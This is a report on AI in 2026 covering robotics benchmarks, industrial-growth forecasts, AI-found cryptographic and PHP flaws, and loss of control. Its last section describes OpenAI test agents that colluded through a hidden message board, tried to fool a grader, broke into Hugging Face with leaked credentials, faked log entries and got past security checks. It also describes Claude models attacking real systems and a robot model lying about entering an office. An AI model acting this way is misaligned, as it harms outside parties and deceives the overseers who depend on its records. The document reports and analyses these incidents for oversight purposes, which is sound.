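On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

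Five days later, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid by writing and running code. The humanoid had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model got five practice episodes, from which it could keep only its notes and code. It was then tested in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

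Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, and walking the robot to its goal. It succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Every other model also completed the walking task every time. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. A language model can evidently learn some physical tasks with very little practice, but the test involved no real robot, so nobody knows whether the same code would work on one.

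Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's humanoid robots took metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the task took or how fast the line was running.

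Without those details, it is hard to judge how close the robots are to being useful. If the 96% applies to each bracket and a container needs ten, about a third of containers would have at least one mistake (0.96^10 is 0.66). The same model's laboratory results varied widely from task to task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rates rose from 0 to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, but only from 0 to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

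Robots are improving quickly, though. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, compares each new leader with π0, the best system in the company's index in October 2024. For two years, the leader's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, and Astra's odds are now about 100 to 1.

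A robot can be very likely to outperform an older rival and still not be useful. On the hardest tasks in one benchmark with real robots, the top language model fully finishes only one in ten, and each finished task takes about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens. Playground projects that if the pace since September holds for a year, the top model will finish nine in ten. Each finished task would then take about 3 minutes and $12, because less would be wasted on failed attempts. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. The faster forecast extrapolates from three months of data, and two models released eight days apart account for most of the rise. Even $12 for three minutes is far more than the $1.30 that a worker on $26 an hour earns in that time.

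### Why code improves faster than movement

Training by trial and error needs a quick way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Lean can check a proof, and automatic tests can check code. No such checker exists for a folded shirt, so a person has to judge it, or a company has to build a system that can.

Trials in software are also fast. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. A robot's trials are slower because it has to move in real time, and somebody has to put the objects back before the next attempt. At three minutes an attempt, a robot working day and night would take nearly six years to make a million attempts. A company can share the work among many robots, but it has to buy and repair every one of them, while copying a program costs almost nothing.

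Mistakes also do more damage in the physical world. A wrong movement can break the robot or injure someone, while a wrong proof only wastes some computing time. Transformer cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case study of self-driving cars. The cars' development followed a path similar to AlphaZero's, but took decades instead of hours because safety and practical problems limited how quickly each version could learn.

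Language models also had a head start because people had already written the books and websites the models learned from, while no comparable record of movement existed. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), which presents a simulator for training robots, describes real-world robot data as slow and expensive to collect. Google tried to collect it with an "arm farm", where robot arms practised around the clock, but later closed the farm, according to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*.

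Part of the difficulty is the hardware. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and an average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand. Inference Magazine describes robot hands with 17 and 94 touch sensors, and one built by NASA that can carry 9 kg. Some companies have now fitted thousands of sensors into a single fingertip, but Newman (2026) reports in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that none of these companies has made the sensors tough enough for heavy use. AI might suggest a better material, but someone still has to make it and test whether it survives a month of work.

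### From simulation to a real machine

Simulation avoids several of these problems because a simulated robot practises at high speed and never wears out, and the computer scores its attempts. But skills learned in simulation can fail on real machines because the simulation gets some of the physics wrong, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap.

The gap between simulation and reality is sometimes small. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) recounts how the startup Figure taught simulated robots to walk, collecting years' worth of practice in a few hours. When Figure transferred the trained model to a real robot, the robot walked "with no tweaks or changes".

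Hammering a nail has gone less well. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand that learned purely by trial and error gripped the hammer awkwardly. The experiment did not measure what happens on a real machine, but Lee uses it to explain why skills learned in simulation tend not to transfer to one. A simulator has to calculate all the forces and friction between the hand and the hammer, and if its calculations are even slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that works only in the simulator. Walking is easier because, as the robotics executive Brian Machado says, "the floor doesn't do anything."

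Lee thinks most valuable robot work is closer to hammering than to walking, because it involves objects that bend, spill or slip. Code and mathematics are at the other extreme. A program follows the same rules in training as in use, and a proof that passes Lean's checks in training would pass them anywhere.

Robots' legs have improved much faster than their hands. At Beijing's robot games in August 2026, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds. The previous year's winner took 21.5 seconds. Candelon and Asséo (2026) add in *The jagged frontier gets a body* that the robot could not stop and crashed into the barrier beyond the finish line.

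Companies can narrow the gap by training on data from real work. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋子乔, 2026) reports that Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said a few weeks of further training had improved the Google model a lot, and that its performance dropped only slightly on the real Mercedes-Benz line. Cardenas sells these robots, so he has an incentive to describe them favorably, but a small drop is plausible for a narrow task that involves the same brackets and bins every day.

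Good behaviour in writing can also fail to carry over to controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in writing and then simulated, with the model controlling a robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how often they would happen in ordinary use. But a developer that had tested its model only in writing would have missed these failures.

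### Would a better AI researcher solve robotics?

A software loop could produce an AI that is superb at AI research. Sceptics doubt that this would help much with physical work, because AI gets good at a task by practising it where feedback is easy to get, and in a data centre that is true of research but not of plumbing. Much of the data AI would need does not exist yet, because workers have never written down the skills involved. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster quoted in Transformer, expects AI to need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories in every single field" (trajectories are step-by-step records of someone doing a task).

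The researcher Tom Reed told Transformer that even filming everyone at the chipmaker TSMC would not be a quick solution. He thinks collecting enough footage to begin would take months, the first attempt to learn from it would fail, and many such delays could add several years to the process.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that the sceptics are assuming today's data-hungry algorithms, whereas AI researchers inside a data centre could invent one that learns from as little data as a person does. Forethought accepts that trained networks transfer badly to new tasks. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, for example, but the same algorithm can train another network to play it. Similarly, the transformer was designed for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control.

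Forethought argues that with such an algorithm, collecting the data would be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job. Some companies would refuse to share their data, but their competitors might share theirs. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the software explosion. It also concedes that data problems would slow the explosion itself, but probably wouldn't double its length.

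Forethought is right to distinguish a network from its learning algorithm, but its examples don't fully support its argument. The transformer can learn to control robots, but it still needs a lot of robot data. The ability to learn from very little data has to transfer to robotics, and Forethought says it is unclear how much better language models have become at this when they train from scratch. Its best example is the human brain, which evolved for hunting and gathering but can also learn string theory. That transfer went from the physical world to abstract thought, and AI would have to make it in the opposite direction. In AI's favour, companies could test each new algorithm on a few real machines and keep the ones that transferred, whereas evolution never selected brains for their ability to learn string theory.

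The robot benchmarks of 2026 partly support both sides. In July, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. In a simulated contest in October, they beat a specialised robot model at following instructions and understanding space, but did worse at complex movements such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it clumsily until the researchers told it to use the handles. By late November, language models held the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system built for robots.

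Among the 21 language models in that index, those better at coding are usually better at controlling robots too, which suggests that digital skill carries over. But Astra is far better with robots than its coding scores predict. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by only 7 points, while the robot rating rose by 317. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the coding percentile rose by 20 points and the robot rating by only 70.

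Playground believes that labs trained the newest leading models specifically for robots, though public results cannot confirm this. If so, the sceptics are right that physical skills need their own data and not just better coding. But the speed of the improvement would also support Forethought's view, because it would mean a lab can add those skills within months once it decides to.

Head cameras also do not record how hard a worker is pressing, though this may matter less than it seems. Robots at Physical Intelligence learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter from vision alone, after people had demonstrated the tasks by remote control. In an interview with Scientific American, someone who had set difficult tasks for robots recalled expecting both to require a sense of force. But training by demonstration usually takes hundreds of examples of a single task, far more than a person needs.

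AI may also be able to skip much of the robotics research. A reader of Inference Magazine pointed out that people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so a truly superhuman AI should manage at least as well. It could then use existing robots to do whatever a skilled human operator can make them do, though somebody would still have to build enough of them.

### Robots that build robots

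Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes how physical production could grow faster and faster once robots and factories are good enough to make more robots and factories. Forethought expects this to start after the software explosion, because physical tasks are more varied and there is less data on them.

Physical capability would also improve more slowly than software. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years to do the same. A company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once, but if it designed a perfect humanoid robot, it would still need years to manufacture millions of them.

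In Forethought's account, the first big gains come from people. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them as they worked. If this brought average workers up to the level of the best, their output would roughly double. Bringing average firms up to the level of the best would triple output again, and moving office workers into manual jobs might double it once more. Together, these changes would raise output about tenfold without any new robots. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the best firms may also have better machines, which advice cannot provide.

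After that, growth would depend on how quickly robots could double their own number. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate that, with today's physical technology and unlimited AI to direct it, a doubling would take about a year.

One estimate is based on American factories, whose annual output is worth about half as much as their buildings and machines. If they made only more factories and machines, they would double their stock in about two years, and good AI management might cut that time by half or more. The other estimate assumes a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as an ordinary worker. It would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories would lengthen that to a year or two, and free AI labour for design and management could bring it back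 to about a year.

Both calculations assume that AI can control a robot as well as people control their own bodies. The dishwasher results show that it cannot yet do this. The factory calculation also counts everything American factories make, but a bottling plant cannot easily switch to making robot joints.

Growth would speed up as robots got cheaper. If the cost of a robot halves, the same effort makes twice as many, so the number of robots doubles in half the time. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the cost halves. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, would take if the first doubling took a year.

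| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Years for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 7.5 |
| Cost never falls | 10 |

Forethought thinks the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks or even days, because rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. These animals show that fast replication is physically possible, but not that anyone could build machines that replicate as fast and also make everything a modern economy needs.

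### What the length of the lag depends on

People have forecast general-purpose robots badly for decades. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who in 2005 promised a robot in every household by 2020. Current forecasts depend heavily on where the robot has to work. Candelon and Asséo expect robots to handle parts on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and give general help at home in 10 to 15. Asséo invests in robotics, so may have a reason to be optimistic.

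For AI to run an economy by itself, robots would also have to mine, build power stations and repair each other. None of these dates marks when they could do that, and robots handling the same brackets on an assembly line every day are poor evidence that they could. Whether AI would need any of this to take power is a separate question.

The forecasts also start from different dates. Forethought's estimate of one year for learning most jobs starts when the software explosion ends, while Candelon and Asséo count from today. If a shortage of chips for experiments delayed the explosion, Forethought's date would also be later, but ordinary progress in robotics would continue in the meantime.

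The largest uncertainty is probably whether an algorithm developed on digital tasks would let a robot learn from as little practice as a person needs. Researchers could test this long before AI research is fully automated. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so researchers could give a robot 20 hours with a machine it has never seen and compare it with a human beginner. Forethought's timetable would look more likely if each new generation of algorithms needed much less practice than the last, while the sceptics' timetable would look more likely if robots improved only when companies collected more demonstrations.

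Fast learning would not produce durable fingertips or a billion robots, and people could slow things down by withholding data, refusing an AI's instructions or blocking new factories. A forecast can therefore be about a year if it includes only the time AI needs to learn the jobs. Including the time needed to build the machines adds two to ten years, even if the first doubling takes only a year and nobody tries to slow the process.

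## AI-driven hacking in 2026: how much harm code alone can do

Hacking is a good test of whether AI that is strong only in software can do great damage, because breaking into a hospital's computers does not require a robot. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that someone using AI still needs a laboratory to build a biological weapon but can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. AI companies also have commercial reasons to make their models good at code, and a model that understands code well can find flaws in it.

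In 2026 AI found serious weaknesses in both the software that runs websites and the mathematics that protects them. The known damage from these discoveries was small, partly because defenders found the weaknesses first, which may not always happen.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves that a message or website is genuine. HAWK, a candidate for a US government standard, was a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for about $100,000.

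The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, it cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery put no one's data at risk. But HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which removed much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

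The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Mythos Preview also took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to confirm that the attack worked.

By December, AI had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not say which kinds. US agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies have not cracked encryption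 but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

That prospect alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes and breaks codes. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that telling the companies to stop is unwise and won't work. Anthropic and OpenAI say that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a strong objection if rivals can do the work themselves, but a pause could give defenders more time if rivals would have to steal it.

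### Can defence move as fast as attack?

Chan and colleagues argue that in hacking, unlike in biology, threats and countermeasures could both develop at the speed of AI. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner and help write the fix. The owner can then send the fix to every user almost for free.

Defenders might even gain from an arms race. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later, because a fixed program has a limited number of flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently has the same chance of finding each one. The table shows the average number of flaws an attacker could use.

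| Chance of finding each flaw | If the defender fixes every flaw it finds | If the defender fixes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

When attackers and defenders both get better AI, a careful defender becomes less safe for a while and then much safer, while one who fixes nothing only becomes less safe. Real software also keeps changing, and every new feature or repair can add flaws, so even the careful defender never quite finishes fixing them.

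*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports on 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. Defending agents patched 54.3% of flaws, while attacking agents gained entry 28.3% of the time. The difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep the systems running and stop every intrusion. Attackers had no large advantage in these contests, but the defending agents could change a system immediately, which few real organisations allow.

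Better evidence comes from companies that used Mythos Preview on their own products. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access through Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares firms in the programme with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

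The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure also fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%. Mosk thinks defenders were finding flaws that attackers had not yet discovered. But the share would fall even if finding more flaws stopped no attacks. If attackers still exploit 14 flaws when the number disclosed rises from 1,000 to 2,500, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.56%.

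Mosk found no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited. Publishing many more flaws therefore does not seem to have helped attackers, though it was reasonable to worry that it would, and it has not visibly reduced attacks either. It may reduce them later, when attackers have models that could have found the flaws these firms have already fixed.

### The PHP flaws and the wait for fixes

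Mosk's data show when a company published a fix but not whether its customers installed it. Getting the fix installed was the hard part in October 2026, after security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

The PHP team scheduled the fixes for 21 October, but word of the flaws leaked early. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's later finding that someone had tried to exploit them on 17 October, four days before a fix existed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By late October attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of large-scale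 attacks.

In *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), Irei asked whether the alarm had been an overreaction. It is hard to tell, because the alarm may have prevented attacks by making administrators act quickly. The flaws may also have been hard to exploit reliably, or intruders may have got in unnoticed. The security company OffSeq recorded attempts from only nine internet addresses in the first 48 hours (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026), but it was watching a small set of decoys and would have missed most of what happened elsewhere.

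Other flaws have drawn large attacks within days. *Ninety minutes* (Jong, 2026) reports that the security company Patchstack blocked more than 65,000 attempts to exploit a critical flaw in the website software WordPress after it was disclosed in July 2026. Attackers can often work out a flaw by studying its fix, so users may have little time to install a fix once it is published.

Many organisations are slow to install fixes. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. A business that took the full two weeks to install the PHP fix would have been exposed for 18 days after the first known attempt. The flaws go back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, but OffSeq lists fixes only for version 7.4 and later. Owners of sites on older versions would have to upgrade, which can mean rewriting parts of the site.

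Murphy and Stone call businesses like these trailing-edge organisations. They run old software, employ few security staff and invest little because they do not expect anyone to attack them. That has often been a reasonable assumption, since skilled hackers are scarce and prefer richer targets. AI could change this by making attacks cheaper. Suppose breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 worth of a hacker's time and brings in $2,000 on average. A hacker motivated by money would not bother. If an AI agent can do it for $50, every such firm becomes a profitable target.

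Faster discovery can also overload organisations that do try to keep up. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models fixes as a queue. An IT department that can test and install 40 fixes a month keeps up if it receives 30. If AI doubles the number it receives to 60, the backlog grows by 20 every month. AI could also help test and install the fixes, but the department would have to trust it to change systems that people are using.

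Replacing encryption takes longer still. The new post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, but both companies expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems over. They had planned to take several years. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that some equipment organisations buy today may be impossible to secure later. A new standard also cannot protect data that has already been copied, and the NSA warns, in a notice quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can.

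### Who gains while the best models are restricted

Restricting access to a model gives those who have it a head start. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 in a US government test of how well models can exploit software flaws, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best public model. The first Glasswing members included Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose software runs on a large share of the world's computers and phones. When they fix a flaw, every customer who installs the update is protected from it. In June Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

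The programme indirectly helped organisations outside it. Independent researchers, who are paid for reporting flaws, now had to compete with Mythos Preview when searching members' code. After the launch, those who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

Still, this is a weak substitute for having the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a country whose adversaries attack with the best models while its own defenders are cut off from them by price, poor infrastructure or another state's export rules. Even countries that have access can lose it if the supplier or the supplier's government withdraws it.

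Defenders' head start ends when attackers get similar models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. Once these models catch up with Mythos Preview, attackers will be able to search cheaply for any flaws defenders missed and target any organisation that has not installed the fixes. A few months may be plenty for a browser maker that can update its users' computers automatically, but it is very little time for a hospital that expects to keep a scanner for ten years and needs the manufacturer's approval to change its software.

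### From hacked computers to physical harm

Hacking hurts people physically when they depend on the hacked computers for medical treatment, electricity or supplies. Paoletto (2026) notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography protects cars and city power grids as well as bank accounts. The best-known cases happened before AI could do much of the hacking, and most of them did damage by interrupting a service rather than destroying equipment.

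In May 2017 a self-spreading program called WannaCry locked computers across England's National Health Service. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. The National Audit Office reported an estimate of more than 19,000 cancelled appointments, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care. A hospital that cannot open its records has to turn patients away, so an attack like this can disrupt care without controlling any medical machinery.

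Hacking can also disrupt payments and deliveries. In 2024 criminals disabled Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims in the United States, and some pharmacies could not check whether patients' insurance would cover their drugs. After an attack on its office computers in 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a major fuel pipeline for several days as a precaution. Filling stations ran dry, although the attackers had not taken control of the pipeline.

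Causing physical damage by controlling machinery directly is much harder. Operators often separate the machines' network from the office network. An attacker who gets from the office network to the machines has to learn what each command does at that particular plant, and mechanical safety devices may still prevent the worst outcome. In a UK AI Security Institute test described by Mosk, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and taking over an office network would be only the first part of an attack on a power station.

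Even a successful attack on machinery may not have lasting effects. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment by hand and restored power within hours. An AI might help someone black out a city in an evening, but the attacker would have to damage equipment that is slow to replace, or keep getting back in faster than the operators could shut them out, to keep the power off.

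### What the physical lag slows down

AI's weakness in the physical world gives people some protection from AI-driven hacking. AI cannot send robots to sabotage a substation or stop a repair crew, and people can often run essential equipment without the hacked computer. Permanent destruction is therefore much less likely than a few days of disruption. This weakness does not prevent the theft of money or secrets, which can happen entirely on computers.

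The lag also holds back defenders, who often have to do physical work as well as digital work, while attackers need only the digital part. AI can write a fix in minutes, but it cannot replace an old controller in a water plant or visit ten thousand clinics to install updates.

Repair by hand also works best when attacks are rare. Suppose a country has 30 crews and each crew takes two hours to restore a substation. If hackers disable 30 substations, the power is back in two hours. If AI lets the same hackers disable 300, the last customers wait 20 hours, and the crews may have to start again if the attackers still have access. Companies that have dismissed the staff who knew how to run the equipment by hand would take longer.

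## The Hugging Face break-in: losing control of agents that exist only as software

In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, each supposed to be taking a hacking test alone, found a way to communicate with each other. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could have stopped them by ending the tests, but it did not know what they were doing.

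Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily stop or correct them. These agents did act against OpenAI's wishes. They were not hard to stop once someone had noticed them, but OpenAI did not notice them until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

### How the break-in happened

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had relaxed its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

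Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked hopeless, and that the ones that worked longest tried increasingly risky methods.

The agents communicated by leaving messages in an internal service that OpenAI used to supply them with software. They had first done this in May, during training.

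| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages and reached the internet | One OpenAI team noticed both in late May |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took administrator access to the internal service, then overloaded it | OpenAI investigated from 5 July and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages |
| 7 to 9 July | Started a new message board | OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July |
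| 10 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 13 to 19 July | Took administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate |

The managers who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They fixed a security problem in the service and let the tests resume. Erasing the messages had little effect because the agents still had the tendencies that had led them to write messages, and they were communicating again within a day.

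In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. Within hours of starting the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they got the answer, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it. But OpenAI's grader checked only the answer, so they would have got full marks by submitting the answers they could already produce.

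One agent with a large budget acted as a manager and gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own test but might help the others learn about the grader. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next morning the agents discovered a way to read private files, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during that period took part. They eventually ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied a limited amount of private data.

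### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. They used an AI system to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found that 97 were interested in the grader. About 60% were mainly interested in the grader, while roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. Both accounts describe cheating on a test, but they suggest different precautions, because hiding the solutions better would not deter an agent that wanted to tamper with the marking.

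Neither investigation found that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face or escape from OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word if it means that the model went far beyond what OpenAI intended, not that it had developed malicious goals.

The lack of malice is only partly reassuring, because many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of communicating came from training models to work in teams. It also found that the agents did not consistently question goals that came from other agents.

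Ethical objections sometimes changed what agents did. A few agents refused to join. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into helping), and the first dropped the idea. But no agent warned a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only between three and six that considered it.

Even if nearly all agents would refuse to attack another company, their refusals provide little protection when thousands of agents are running. If 99% of 20,000 agents would refuse, 200 would still be willing, and only one of them has to find a way in and tell the others.

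Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. At least 20% of those studied expressed interest in doing so, and about 7% succeeded in faking some entries. The successful fakes were small tests, and investigators found no case of an agent erasing the record of something it had already done. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents wanted to deceive the grader, not people. Agents also often tried to get past automated security checks, and a few described malicious files in innocent terms.

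It is uncertain how far that written reasoning can be trusted. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that it does not always accurately reflect a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The investigators' first search for deception missed the faked entries, so they may have missed subtler ones too. OpenAI also limited what they could investigate. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and they could not question the main model.

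### Anthropic's models and the tests that were real

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models did not have to break out of a closed test environment first because, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes, Anthropic had accidentally given them internet access.

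The models had been told they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

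OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was a real company, while Anthropic's models had reason to believe their actions had no real consequences. That belief may be the easier problem to fix, since a company can check its network settings and train models to stop when a simulation looks real. But the problem also makes safety tests riskier. Testers often have to tell a model that an exercise is harmless to find out what it can do, and if they are wrong, they have given it permission to attack someone.

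### Why automated research strains control

OpenAI had assigned these agents to tests, not to the design of its next model. As companies give agents more of their research, the same weaknesses could affect how the companies build and check new models, and people would have more of the agents' work to supervise.

Agents already produce too much work for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had records from about 1,300 agents, many of them millions of tokens long. If each record had only a million tokens, the collection would contain about a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours each working day would need more than 30 years to read it all.

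Agents can also act faster than people can respond. One announced a risky step on the message board, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody objected. A person checking the board once an hour would have seen the proposal and the result at the same time. In other cases, people may not find out for months. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government Medicare statistics website in June, and the authorities were not notified until September.

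Chan and colleagues warn that people could also lose the expertise to find and fix problems, along with opportunities to use it. A researcher who writes training code every day learns what normal code and normal results look like. One who has only approved AI-written code for two years may see a strange result and not know where to start. A company could prevent some of this by paying people to do part of the work by hand, but they would do it more slowly than AI.

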